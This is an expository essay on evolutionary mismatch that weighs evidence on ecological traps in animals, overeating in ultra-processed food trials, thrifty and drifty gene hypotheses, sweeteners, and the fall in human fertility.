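Preference is hard to measure in the wild. The most crowded habitat may not be the preferred one, because dominant animals may have driven the others into it, yet many researchers infer preference from counts. Weldon and Haddad (2005), which Robertson and Hutto rate as strong evidence, avoided this problem in a study of indigo buntings, songbirds that like forest edges. The study used clearings that experimenters had cut in different shapes, some with much more edge than others. Older males held more of the territories in the clearings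 with more edge, and the birds there were more likely to return the next year. These are good signs of preference, since older males can usually take the places they want. Yet pairs in those clearings raised fewer young, presumably because nest predators also favor edges.

A trap that meets all three conditions may still not cause a population to decline. A nest site that does badly one year may do well the next, so Robertson and Hutto warn against inferring long-term decline from a single measure of breeding success. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015) modelled linked populations in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* and found that traps do most harm when they are common, very attractive and greatly reduce fitness. Another model, in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, suggests that extinction is more likely when existing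 habitat deteriorates than when people add a new bad habitat. If so, the most dangerous traps may look ordinary, like the longspurs' fields, and get less attention than the bizarre ones.

Schlaepfer and colleagues note that a trapped population can die out if it becomes too small before it adapts. Adaptation can be slow even when experimenters try to bring it about. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) selected spider mites for their choice of host plant over ten generations. The mites kept choosing cucumber over tomato, although this choice became maladaptive during the experiment.

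Adapting quickly to one change can leave a population vulnerable to the next. Robertson and Blumstein mention a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly that was destroyed by an evolutionary trap, a case Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan described in 2018. Cattle ranching had brought a European plantain to a meadow in Nevada. Caterpillars survived better on the plantain than on their native host, and over several decades the butterflies evolved to lay their eggs only on the plantain. After the ranchers withdrew their cattle in 2005, grass grew up around the plantain and shaded it, and the caterpillars, which need warmth, died out.

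### How often animals fail

Robertson and Hutto looked for every published case of an ecological trap and found 45 papers that claimed to show one or were cited elsewhere as showing one. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and only five met all three conditions. They concluded that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both.

The count had grown by 2019. Robertson and Blumstein searched 594 papers and found 43 that clearly demonstrated a trap in species whose extinction risk the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed. Those 43 papers covered 100 species. The 594 papers are not a random sample of animals, or even of attempts to find a trap, so 43 in 594 should not be read as a failure rate.

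About half of the trapped species were threatened with extinction, compared with 12 per cent of birds and 20 per cent of mammals. Traps may have helped to endanger them, but Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge that scientists may study rare species more often. The evidence is uneven in other ways too. An earlier review, *When good animals love bad habitats*, found that almost all the field studies suggesting traps were of birds. Swearer, Morris and colleagues report in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems* that marine scientists have paid the subject little attention.

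Publication adds a further bias, since a striking failure makes a better paper than an animal that copes. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)*, which covers 87 meta-analyses in ecology and evolutionary biology, estimates that the typical study has a 15 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and that published effects are about four times too large. These estimates are for the whole field, and those for traps could be better or worse. But in a neighbouring subject, Sanllorente, Blanco-Urdillo and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on urban arthropod diversity* that results showing harm from cities were more likely to be published.

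Cities offer the best available check, because researchers there have measured both what animals prefer and how well they do. *What do we know (and need to know)* (2021) combined 646 results from 38 papers on 29 species. Overall, urban habitats worked more as safe sites than as traps. Many species preferred the more built-up places and did at least as well there as elsewhere. But the results varied widely and depended partly on how researchers had measured preference and success. The sample is probably also biased toward species that can live in cities, since those that cannot are unlikely to appear in a study of urban animals.

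Some of these successes are luck. Chimney swifts used to nest mainly in hollow trees and now nest mostly in chimneys, because a dark vertical shaft with rough walls happens to be similar enough to a hollow tree. The swift's old preference carried over to a new object, as the jewel beetle's did, but in this case the new object was a suitable place to nest. Estimating how often inherited drives fail would require choosing a set of drives before knowing how they had turned out, and counting successes like the swift's as well as failures like the beetle's.

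## Food: the best-tested human case

According to the dietary version of the mismatch argument, people overeat because they inherited tastes for sugar, fat and salt, foods rich in them are now cheap, and manufacturers design these foods to appeal. Kevin Hall, a physiologist who led several of the experiments below, told Bonnie Liebman of *Nutrition Action* that the United States grows 15,000 calories of corn, soy, wheat and rice per person per day. Much of that goes to animals, fuel and export, but some becomes very cheap ingredients for packaged food.

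The rest of the hypothesis is harder to test, because people could be getting fatter for reasons other than appetite. They might use less energy than their ancestors, now that machines do the heavy work. Their bodies might store energy unusually well, as Neel's thrifty genotype implies. Or the composition of modern food might bypass the body's controls on eating without making the food more attractive. Any of these could be true without the others, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

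### Twenty people on a hospital ward

The best-known experiment tested ultra-processed food, industrial products made largely from cheap ingredients and additives, such as soft drinks, chicken nuggets and many breakfast cereals. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (2019), Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues had ten men and ten women live on a research ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on a diet that got more than 80 per cent of its calories from such products and two weeks on a diet with none, in random order. The researchers offered each person about twice as much food as they needed and let them eat as much or as little as they liked. They matched the meals offered on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and roughly for protein.

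People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. All the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed.

Every participant finished the trial, and it compared each person with themselves, so it is strong evidence that the kind of food can make people overeat, but much weaker evidence about what happens over years. The difference averaged 508 calories over both weeks but 459 in the second week alone. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, it would have vanished about a month after the trial ended. There is no particular reason to expect a linear decline, but two weeks of data can't rule one out, and the review *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* also urges caution about inferring long-term weight from a short trial.

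The result also fits poorly with the simplest form of the hypothesis. People ate about the same amount of sugar on both diets, 93 grams a day against 97, and rated the meals about equally pleasant. If ultra-processed food worked like the herring gulls' oversized eggs, we would expect people to like it more. However, Hall and colleagues did not design the trial to test this. A typical ultra-processed diet contains more sugar, fat and salt than a home-cooked one, and they deliberately removed most of that difference. They think the gap in intake might have been larger if they had left it in.

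### What it is about the food

One likely cause is energy density, the number of calories in a gram of food. Hall and colleagues matched the average density of the two sets of meals, partly by serving drinks with dissolved fibre alongside the ultra-processed food, but drinks do little to fill people up. The solid food in the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 calories per gram, against 1.06 in the unprocessed ones. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster.

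Hall's second trial separated energy density from "hyperpalatable" foods, which combine a lot of fat with sugar or salt, or a lot of carbohydrate with salt. The definition depends on ingredients, not on how much anyone enjoys the food. Participants ate four diets for a week each. Hall's *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (2024) presented interim results from the first 18 people. Intake differed between the diets in steps of roughly 170, 630 and 200 calories a day, for a total difference of 1,000. These figures and Hall's description to Liebman suggest that the steps run as follows.

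| Diet | Calories per gram of solid food | Share of calories from hyperpalatable foods | Extra calories eaten per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% | – |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 1.01 | 55% | about 170, possibly chance |
| Ultra-processed, dense only | 1.90 | 56% | about 800 |
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 1.95 | 74% | about 1,000 |

Energy density accounts for most of the effect. The remaining 200 calories could be due to hyperpalatable foods or to chance. According to the registry record reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, the trial finished in August 2025 with 66 people enrolled, so the final estimates may differ from these.

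People eat a smaller weight of food when it has more calories per gram, but the reduction doesn't fully make up for the extra calories. If they instead stopped after a fixed weight of food, they would eat about the right number of calories when food had about one calorie per gram and far too many when it had two. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 1,680 meals from the first trial and found that people ate 57 per cent more food by weight on the unprocessed diet than on the ultra-processed one. The average unprocessed meal weighed 666 grams and supplied 719 calories. The same weight of ultra-processed food would have supplied about 1,300 calories, but people stopped at 830. By eating less, they corrected for about four fifths of the difference in density, and the remaining fifth was enough to make them gain weight.

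Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that appetite is more discerning than people usually assume, because humans inherit a tendency to seek out micronutrients. On the unprocessed diet, people left steak, pasta and cream on their plates and ate large helpings of fruit and vegetables, which are low in calories but supplied many of the vitamins and minerals. On the ultra-processed diet, manufacturers had added vitamins to energy-rich foods, so the best sources of vitamin A were pancakes and French toast sticks, and people no longer needed to fill up on plants. If they are right, the change in diet removed a limit on eating rather than strengthening an existing attraction to certain foods.

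This is an interesting idea with little direct support so far. The trial did not vary the vitamins independently of everything else. People ate 99 per cent of the blueberries but only 25 per cent of the side salad, which fits a taste for sweetness at least as well as a search for micronutrients. The same analysis found that people ate more at meals where fat and carbohydrate supplied similar shares of the energy. Ultra-processed lunches and dinners came closer to an even split, partly because many of their components already mixed the two.

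Other trials have tested protein and eating speed. If people eat until they have had enough protein, a diet with slightly less protein will lead them to eat more of everything else. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most half of their result. In the 2025 trial *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 young adults spent 54 hours on each of two ultra-processed diets. They ate 196 fewer calories a day when protein supplied 30 per cent of the energy instead of 13 per cent, but still ate more than they burned.

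In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that slow eating and one with textures that speed it up. Eating speed affected how much people ate throughout. Nestle (2024) describes a Japanese trial by Hamano and colleagues that linked overeating on ultra-processed food to less chewing. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because in Hall's interim results people ate all four diets at about the same pace.

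In the longest of these trials, researchers in Britain supplied 55 overweight adults living at home with each kind of diet for eight weeks. Both diets met official guidelines for healthy eating. The review *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that people lost 2 per cent of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1 per cent on ultra-processed food. So people do not inevitably gain weight on ultra-processed food, even when they can eat as much of it as they like.

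Processing itself may matter less than the label "ultra-processed" suggests. Frame's *Are Ultra-Processed Foods Bad for You?* describes a paper in *Science* in which Forde and others argue that randomized trials cannot prove that processing alone makes these foods harmful. Consistent with this, Hall found that people hardly overate on ultra-processed food that was low in both energy density and hyperpalatable items, even though it still contained dyes, preservatives and other additives. Energy density is the leading candidate for what drives overeating, and would play the same role as the polarized light that drew insects to solar panels.

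### Diet or inactivity

*Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* (Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues, 2012) tested a common explanation for obesity, that people move too little. If this is right, hunter-gatherers, who walk, dig and carry for much of the day, should burn more energy than office workers. The study measured energy use in thirty adults among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who got more than 95 per cent of their calories from wild food during the study. The adults drank water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, which leave the body at different rates. From the difference, the researchers calculated how much carbon dioxide each person produced and therefore how much energy they used.

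Hadza men walked about 11 km a day and women about 6 km. The men used 2,649 calories a day, compared with 3,053 for men in Europe and the United States. But the Hadza men weighed 51 kg on average and the Western men 81 kg, and a larger body needs more energy. After adjusting for age and fat-free body weight, Pontzer and colleagues found no difference in daily energy use between Hadza and Western men, or between Hadza and Western women. The sample was large enough to detect a gap of about 4 per cent among women and 8 per cent among men.

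Pontzer's explanation is that the body keeps total energy use within a narrow range, so people who move more use less energy on other functions. The study supports this only indirectly. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity Additive* points out that the researchers estimated the Hadza's resting energy use from equations rather than measuring it. Pontzer and colleagues acknowledge that comparing populations also can't show what would happen if an office worker took up a Hadza routine.

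In 2025, Amanda McGrosky, Herman Pontzer and colleagues published a much larger comparison, which combined measurements of 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including hunter-gatherers, herders, farmers and people in industrial countries. Energy use adjusted for body size was about 6 to 11 per cent lower in richer populations, so the earlier finding of no difference was not quite right in general. But this difference accounted for only about a tenth of the extra body fat that came with economic development. In the 25 populations with suitable records, people had more body fat where ultra-processed food made up more of the diet.

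That leaves diet as the most likely cause, though a comparison of this kind can't prove it. Richer populations differ from poorer ones in many ways, and a heavier person has to eat more to stay the same weight, so high intake is partly a result of obesity. The feeding trials provide some of the missing evidence, because researchers changed the food and intake rose. The trials also give little reason to blame a slower metabolism. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) reports a trial in which people burned slightly more energy after an ultra-processed meal than after a closely matched one. Their insulin also rose more, which may matter for diabetes, but one meal can't show that it does.

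### Thrifty genes and drifting genes

Neel's thrifty genotype hypothesis is a stronger claim than the one about appetite. According to *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses to understand variation*, the hypothesis requires that famines were common enough for selection to favour bodies that were exceptionally good at extracting and storing energy.

The review *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* lists two standard objections to the thrifty-gene hypothesis. Famines may have been too rare or too short to cause much selection, and geneticists have found no direct evidence of specific thrifty genes. The biologist John Speakman added that if such genes had been useful throughout human evolution, nearly everyone should have them by now, yet many people in rich countries stay lean. Even a variant that left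 only 0.1 per cent more copies per generation would rise from 1 to 99 per cent of all copies of the gene in about 230,000 years. Andrew Prentice and colleagues replied in 2008 that famine drives selection largely by reducing fertility, and that it became a serious threat mainly after farming began, which would leave the genes much less time to spread.

Speakman's alternative, the "drifty gene" hypothesis, is that the body keeps its fat between two limits, and that the upper one has been set partly by chance. An animal with too little fat starves when food runs short, and an animal with too much gets caught by predators. In Speakman's view, as *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective* explains it, predators had stopped being much of a threat by about two million years ago, because our ancestors were larger, lived in bigger groups, and had tools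 and fire. Mutations that raised the upper limit then no longer did any harm, so they became more or less common by chance, a process called genetic drift. *The Microbiota and Evolution of Obesity* adds that this would explain why most people are not obese, since chance would have given some people a high upper limit and others a low one.

Genetic evidence does not clearly favour either account. *The Impact of Early Human Migration on Brown Adipose Tissue Evolution* describes work by Speakman's group on nine signs of past selection at genes linked to body mass, four favouring fat storage and five favouring leanness. Three of the four favouring fat storage dated from more than 30,000 years ago, long before farming, which is a problem for Prentice's reply. But nine signs are very few for a trait that depends on many genes, and drift alone would not produce selection for leanness. The predator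 story is also partly conjecture. The review *Obesity* argues for it but allows that the large predators may have died out for reasons unrelated to humans, such as a change in climate.

The claim about appetite does not depend on this debate. It requires only that people who sought out energy-rich food did better on ordinary days, which could have been true even without famines. Even if Speakman is right that our upper limits drifted upwards by chance, a liking for sweet and fatty food could still be an adaptation, and it would do more harm in people whose bodies no longer resist gaining fat. In *Fatness and fitness*, Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016) reached a compatible conclusion by modelling an animal that balances the risk of starving against the risk of being eaten. In the model, selection against carrying slightly too much fat was usually weak, so the pull of an immediate reward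 could easily overcome the animal's controls on weight.

The two claims also differ in what they are meant to explain. Neel and Speakman address why some people gain more weight than others, while the claim about appetite concerns why the average has risen. Hall told Liebman that genes account for 40 to 70 per cent of the variation in body size among people who share an environment, but that genes have not changed enough in half a century to explain the rise in obesity. Both can be true. If everyone in a town starts eating 300 more calories a day, the extra food will cause the whole rise in average weight, but some people will gain much more than others for genetic reasons.

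In the trials, people ate too much of some foods, chiefly energy-dense ones, without finding them noticeably more pleasant. The trials do not show that the taste for sugar, fat and salt drives the overeating, which is a weakness in the claim about appetite. An imperfect sense of fullness may explain the overeating better than a strong desire does.

### Sweetness without the calories

Humans have long eaten sugar. Pontzer and colleagues mention that many hunter-gatherers get a large part of their calories from honey for some of the year. Sweetness that supplies no energy is new. Sucralose is about 600 times as sweet as sugar, but the body absorbs little of it and gets almost no energy from it. It separates the cue (sweetness) from the benefit (energy) so cleanly that it has become, along with ice cream, a stock example in arguments about artificial intelligence.

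*Low Calorie Sweeteners Differ in Their Physiological Effects in Humans* describes studies in which sugar and sweeteners produced different patterns of brain activity, even though people may be unable to tell the tastes apart. *The emerging neurobiology of calorie addiction* discusses work by Domingos and colleagues, who found that certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger, are essential both for sensing calories and for making sugar rewarding. The liking for sugar therefore depends partly on the energy that follows the taste, not only on sweetness.

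This raises the worry that sweetness without energy makes people hungrier. The review *Sucralose* reports that fruit flies fed sucralose for a long time began to eat more, and that the effect ended when researchers took it away. The human results are less alarming. In *Impacts of Acute Sucralose and Glucose on Brain Activity during Food Decisions*, people who had drunk sucralose about an hour earlier showed a weaker brain response to food than people who had drunk water. They also offered slightly less money for snacks, though that difference could be chance. Kathleen Page and colleagues reported in 2025 that 75 adults felt hungrier after sucralose than after sugar, but no hungrier than after water. The simplest explanation is that sugar reduces hunger because it contains energy, which sucralose lacks.

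In 2023 the World Health Organization advised people not to rely on sweeteners to control their weight. The trials it reviewed found slightly lower weight among people who used them, while studies that followed people for years found more obesity among regular users. People who are already gaining weight have a reason to switch to diet drinks, so the long-term studies can't show that the drinks caused the gain. But most of the trials were too short to rule out a slow effect.

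Whether drinking a diet cola counts as a failure of the drive for sweetness depends on the standard. For a forager in a hungry season, choosing sucralose over honey would be a serious mistake. A person today who has plenty to eat gets the sweetness they wanted without the 140 or so calories in a can of ordinary cola. Unless sweeteners turn out to harm health in some other way, that person is better off. There is also no sign that diet drinks change how many children people have, so the drive does not appear to fail by the standard of fitness either. Ordinary cola is a better candidate for a harmful mismatch, even though it still delivers the energy that sweetness has always signalled. Most of its damage is to health, but severe obesity can also reduce fertility.

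## Sex, contraception and small families

Contraception lets people have sex without conceiving, much as sucralose lets them taste sweetness without taking in energy. People often use it to show that humans no longer do what selection shaped them to do, and it seems a stronger example than food because fitness depends on leaving descendants. On the usual account, evolution gave people a sex drive instead of a wish for descendants, and that drive reliably produced children until the pill became available.

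This account is partly wrong, because births began to fall in some countries long before the pill, and most people still want children. So the sex drive can't be the only drive involved.

### How births fell

Demographers usually measure fertility by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if the birth rates of a given year lasted throughout her reproductive life. The United Nations put the world figure at about 2.3 in 2024, down from about 5 in the 1950s. In more than half of all countries it is now below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself. South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75.

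The demographic transition is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Deaths usually fall first, and the population grows quickly until births follow. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* (2012) reports that the main fall in births in most of Europe, from more than five children per mother to fewer than three, happened between the late nineteenth century and about 1970. In Africa, the fall began only in the 1980s, according to Liu and Lummaa (2013).

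Births in France began falling much earlier, by the end of the eighteenth century, when couples had to rely on withdrawal, abstinence and abortion. In England, Clark, Cummins and Curtis (2022), in *How did the European Marriage Pattern Persist?*, find little deliberate limitation of births within marriage before 1880, although late marriage already kept families smaller than they could have been. By the early 1930s, fertility in England, Germany and Sweden had dropped below two children per woman. Condoms were common by then, but the pill did not go on sale until 1960.

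A field trial in Bangladesh gives some idea of how much the supply of contraceptives affects fertility. From 1977, health workers in the Matlab area visited married women at home in about half of the villages and offered them contraceptives, while the other villages had only the ordinary government service. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz estimated that fertility became about 15 per cent lower in the visited villages. The effect is substantial, but Bangladeshi women averaged more than six children in the early 1970s and now average about two, so most of the fall needs another explanation.

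### Status and the number of children

The relationship between social success and fertility troubled evolutionary researchers before low average fertility did. In many pre-industrial societies, men with more wealth or status had more children, as we would expect if people turn resources into offspring. In *Social versus reproductive success*, Vining (1986) argued that modern cities show the opposite pattern: wealthier and more successful people have fewer children. The exception was the generation that had its children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. Vining pointed out that sociobiologists mostly cited this generation to support their theory.

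Status may still bring men more sex, while contraception stops it from producing children. Pérusse tested this in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993) by surveying men in Quebec. Their status was unrelated to how many children they had. Pérusse then used each man's number of partners, and how often he had sex with each, to estimate how many conceptions he could have expected without contraception. Status accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variation in this estimate.

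A measure of this kind depends heavily on the number of partners, because a man can make each one pregnant only about once a year. If each act has a 3 per cent chance of conception, a hundred acts with one partner give 0.95 expected conceptions, while ten acts with each of ten partners give 2.6.

Kanazawa's *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?* (2003) found the same pattern in a large representative sample. Wealthy men had more partners and more sex than poor men, but no more children. Kanazawa concluded that the wealthy men would have had more children in an ancestral environment without effective contraception. This doesn't quite follow, because people might behave differently if sex carried a high risk of pregnancy, and some of the women who slept with these men might have refused.

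Later studies suggest that Vining's pattern is less general than it first appeared. Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, analysed a long-running American survey and found that men with higher incomes had more children, while women with higher incomes tended to have fewer. They warned that other reasonable analyses of the survey give different results. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers across 18 cohorts of military conscripts. Men with the lowest test scores had 0.58 fewer children than men with average scores, and men with the highest had 0.14 more. Even where successful men have more children than other men, their families are usually small.

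### Do small families catch up later?

A couple with two children could still have higher fitness than a couple with six, if the two children leave more descendants than the six. Biologists take this idea seriously. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, notes that an animal reproducing at the maximum possible rate would not succeed in the real world. But each of the two children would have to leave more than three times as many children as each of the six.

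In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) looked for such an advantage among 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace these people's descendants up to 2009.

Small families did bring social success. People from families of seven or more children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations lower than people from families of one or two. The gap in university entrance was much larger, at 0.96 on a comparable scale. Growing up in a small family helped most when the parents were already well off. The advantage persisted but shrank over the next two generations. The size of the original family explained 2 per cent of the variation in education among the children, 1.1 per cent among the grandchildren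 and 0.3 per cent among the great-grandchildren.

Small families did not bring more descendants. To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the person born in Uppsala, and added up the results. The relatedness is one half for a child and one quarter for a grandchild. Fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children a person had, and there was no sign of it levelling off even in the largest families. The people in the study had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximized their fitness. (The youngest of them turned 31 in 1960, so most of their restraint owed nothing to the pill.)

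The study has two weaknesses. Couples who had many children may have been healthier or better off in ways the registers do not record, which would hide some of the disadvantage of a large family. The records also cover nine decades of peace and growing wealth in Sweden, and small, rich families might do better than large, poor ones in a famine or an economic collapse. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews models of this possibility and reports that it is very difficult to find conditions under which the small families do better. No one has shown that the social advantage of such families eventually gives them more descendants.

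*The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation* (Galor and Klemp, 2014) reduces the first problem. It uses church records of 471,412 people in Quebec from before 1800. Couples there normally tried to conceive as soon as they married, so the wait for a first birth depended partly on luck and partly on fecundity, the biological capacity to have children. Galor and Klemp compared siblings to try to isolate the luck. They studied people born by 1685 and counted four generations of their descendants.

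The most successful couples had their first child 65 weeks after marriage, compared with a median of 53. Galor and Klemp set them against highly fecund couples, who had their first child after only 38 weeks:

| Generation | Difference for couples who waited 65 weeks |
|---|---|
| Children | 0.3 fewer |
| Grandchildren | 0.6 more |
| Great-grandchildren | 9.5 more |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 15 more |

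The last figure is about 5 per cent of the average of 294. Galor and Klemp's explanation is that children of less fecund couples were more likely to survive and marry, married younger and were better educated.

Clark and colleagues dispute this. In a larger Quebec database of 626,312 births, they found that a shorter wait for the first child was associated with more surviving children, and that no intermediate wait was best. In England, a woman who married at 17 had about 4.5 children who reached adulthood, compared with 2.5 for a woman who married at 30, and the children of women who married young had slightly larger families themselves. Galor and Klemp's sample is also flawed because it includes only people who had at least one great-great-grandchild. This leaves out lineages that died out, so if low fecundity made dying out more likely, the study underestimates the disadvantage of low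 fecundity.

Large families could have drawbacks in the past. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (2008), a study of three generations in pre-industrial Finland, found that the benefit of each extra birth shrank for landless women but not for landowners. But these drawbacks don't make one or two children the best number for fitness today. Even on Galor and Klemp's figures, the ideal family had only 0.3 fewer children than the families of the most fecund couples, at a time when large families were normal.

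Whether low fertility counts as a mismatch depends on how it compares with reproduction in the ancestral environment. Human numbers grew so slowly before farming that the average woman can't have had many more than two children who survived to have children themselves. The world average is about the same today, since nearly all children now survive. In South Korea it is less than one, so people there have fewer surviving children than their distant ancestors did. In a country like Bangladesh, people have about as many as their ancestors did, but far fewer than they could. Selection also depends on how many they could have, because anyone who inherits a tendency to have four children will leave more descendants than neighbours who stop at two.

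### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for small families is that selection favoured the sex drive because it led to children, and contraception broke that link. This fits the fact that nearly half of all pregnancies worldwide are unintended. It fits France less well. Couples there practised withdrawal over the course of a century, which took deliberate effort, so they must have had some reason to avoid having more children.

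The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan has proposed that people evolved to seek wealth and status and to invest in their children's skills because these things used to lead to more surviving descendants. *When parental care hurts*, a recent review, explains that children used to need fairly few resources, extra training brought modest returns, and many children died. Now children are expensive, employers reward long education, and almost every child survives. Parents therefore keep investing in a few children long after the investment has stopped producing more grandchildren. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children no longer help to produce food, and that relatives who might have helped to raise them live further away.

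This fits the Swedish results, in which small families gained status but did not have more descendants. It also fits Lawson and Mace's (2010) study of British mothers, in which a second child seemed most costly to poorer and less educated mothers, while further children seemed most costly to wealthier and better-educated ones. The account explains childlessness less well, since people without children have nobody to invest in.

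A third explanation is that small families spread because people copy one another. Colleran describes several ways this could happen. Teachers, officials and other admired people may have delayed having children to get their positions, and people who imitated them may have copied their small families along with their other habits. People also spend less time than they used to with relatives, who have a genetic interest in encouraging them to have children.

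The best evidence for this comes from groups that shared an economy but not a culture. In 1877, a London court tried Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for publishing a pamphlet about contraception, and the case made birth control a subject of public discussion. The economists Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon found that fertility then fell in Britain. It also fell among people of British origin in Canada, South Africa and the United States, compared with neighbours of other origins who faced broadly similar wages and costs. The trial may have spread information about contraceptive methods as well as approval of them, so it does not isolate the effect of norms. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues came closer to isolating it in Brazil, where women had fewer children once their area could receive a network whose soap operas mostly featured heroines with one child or none.

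The fourth explanation is that the evolved response still works. Kaj Sotala argues this in a dispute over what human evolution implies about artificial intelligence. He says people evolved a desire to have and protect children as well as a desire for sex, because a baby dies unless somebody wants to look after it. He thinks people have always weighed this desire against others according to their circumstances. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp, have smaller families than farmers, whose children can work. Some foragers also limited their families by infanticide. Among the Ache of Paraguay, parents killed about one child in five, and in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Sotala also cites a survey in which only 22 per cent of people neither had nor wanted children.

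Sotala is right that the desire for children is separate from the desire for sex, and that people limited their families long before modern contraception. But infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. The difference between foragers and farmers is also too small to explain modern families. In 1993, Gillian Bentley and colleagues compared societies without deliberate birth control and found an average of 5.6 births per woman among foragers and 6.6 among intensive farmers. Ache women had about eight. A response that once changed family size by one child would have to change it by four or five to produce the families we see today.

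A more specific rule could produce a change that large. Suppose people evolved to have enough children to be fairly sure that at least one would survive. If half of all children die, independently of one another, a woman with five has a 1 in 32 chance of losing them all. If 99 per cent survive, a woman with one child has only a 1 in 100 chance of losing it. The same rule would lead to large families in the past and very small ones now. Consistent with this, the Finnish study of the demographic transition found that the risk of raising no children to adulthood stayed low while fertility fell. But better survival could equally have kept that risk low without any such rule.

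Such a rule would still be a mismatch, because it would work as it always did but leave fewer surviving children than it used to. Sotala's account is therefore an alternative to the explanation based on the sex drive and the pill, but it casts much less doubt on the general claim that people do not pursue fitness. Rayo and Robson draw that general conclusion from the demographic transition, which they take as evidence that people readily give up expected offspring for other goods.

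To separate the explanations, researchers need cases where one cause changes while the others stay the same:

- If contraception is the main cause, supplying it should sharply reduce births even where parents have no new reason to want fewer children.
- If the cost of raising successful children is the main cause, lowering that cost should raise births, especially among parents who care most about education.
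- If copying is the main cause, births should follow language, religion and the media more closely than they follow wages.
- If people are using an evolved rule for limiting families, foragers who followed it should have had more surviving grandchildren than those who did not.

The trials and natural experiments so far suggest the first three causes all matter. Contraceptives reduced births in Matlab, and soap operas reduced them in Brazil. In the 1990s, Quebec paid up to 8,000 Canadian dollars for a third or later child, and the economist Kevin Milligan estimated that births rose by about a quarter among families eligible for the full amount. None of these effects is nearly large enough to explain the whole transition. On the fourth test, Goodman and colleagues cite some evidence that families in traditional societies were close to the best size for fitness, but they also cite work that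 questions this.

### Will selection raise fertility again?

If some people inherit a stronger tendency to have children, that tendency should spread. A short calculation shows how fast. Let m be the average number of children per person and v the variance of that number. Large families contribute more people to the next generation, so the average child grows up in a family of m + v/m children. If each extra child in the parents' family goes with b more children per person in the next generation, average fertility rises by

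b × v/m.

Suppose m is 1.7, v is 2 and b is 0.1. The average child then comes from a family of about 2.9 children, and fertility rises by 0.12 in one generation. If nothing else changed, fertility would pass 2.1 after four generations, or about 120 years.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page applied this kind of reasoning to population forecasts in 2019. The United Nations had assumed that fertility in rich countries would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead modelled fertility as partly heritable and found that it tended to rise, giving a larger world population than the official forecasts. In 2014, Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist had reached a similar result for family size passed on through upbringing, but they also found that fertility can stay low indefinitely if new ways of life that discourage large families keep appearing and spread faster than selection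 can remove the old ones.

Selection does seem to be acting on reproduction. Goodman and colleagues describe selection for an earlier first birth as one of the most consistent findings in both traditional and modern populations. On the Canadian island of Île aux Coudres, Emmanuel Milot and colleagues found that women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years, and they attributed much of the change to genes. But that population had not yet begun to limit births, so although the result shows that human reproduction can evolve quickly, it doesn't show that people are now evolving to want more children.

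The main uncertainty is how much of the tendency children inherit. Clark and colleagues found that in England and Quebec before 1850, the correlation between mothers and daughters in age at marriage was only 0.05 to 0.09. The local average predicted a woman's age at marriage much better than her mother's age at marriage did. The genes involved may also differ from one setting to another. In 2017, Felix Tropf and colleagues pooled data from seven populations and could no longer detect up to 75 per cent of the genetic influence on number of children that they had found within single populations. A gene that raises fertility in one generation may have no effect on it in the next, in which case selection would not consistently favour that gene.

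Culture can also change fertility much faster than selection does. Finland's fertility rate fell from 1.87 in 2010 to 1.26 in 2023. That drop is about five times as large as the rise the calculation above predicts for a whole generation, and it took less than half as long.

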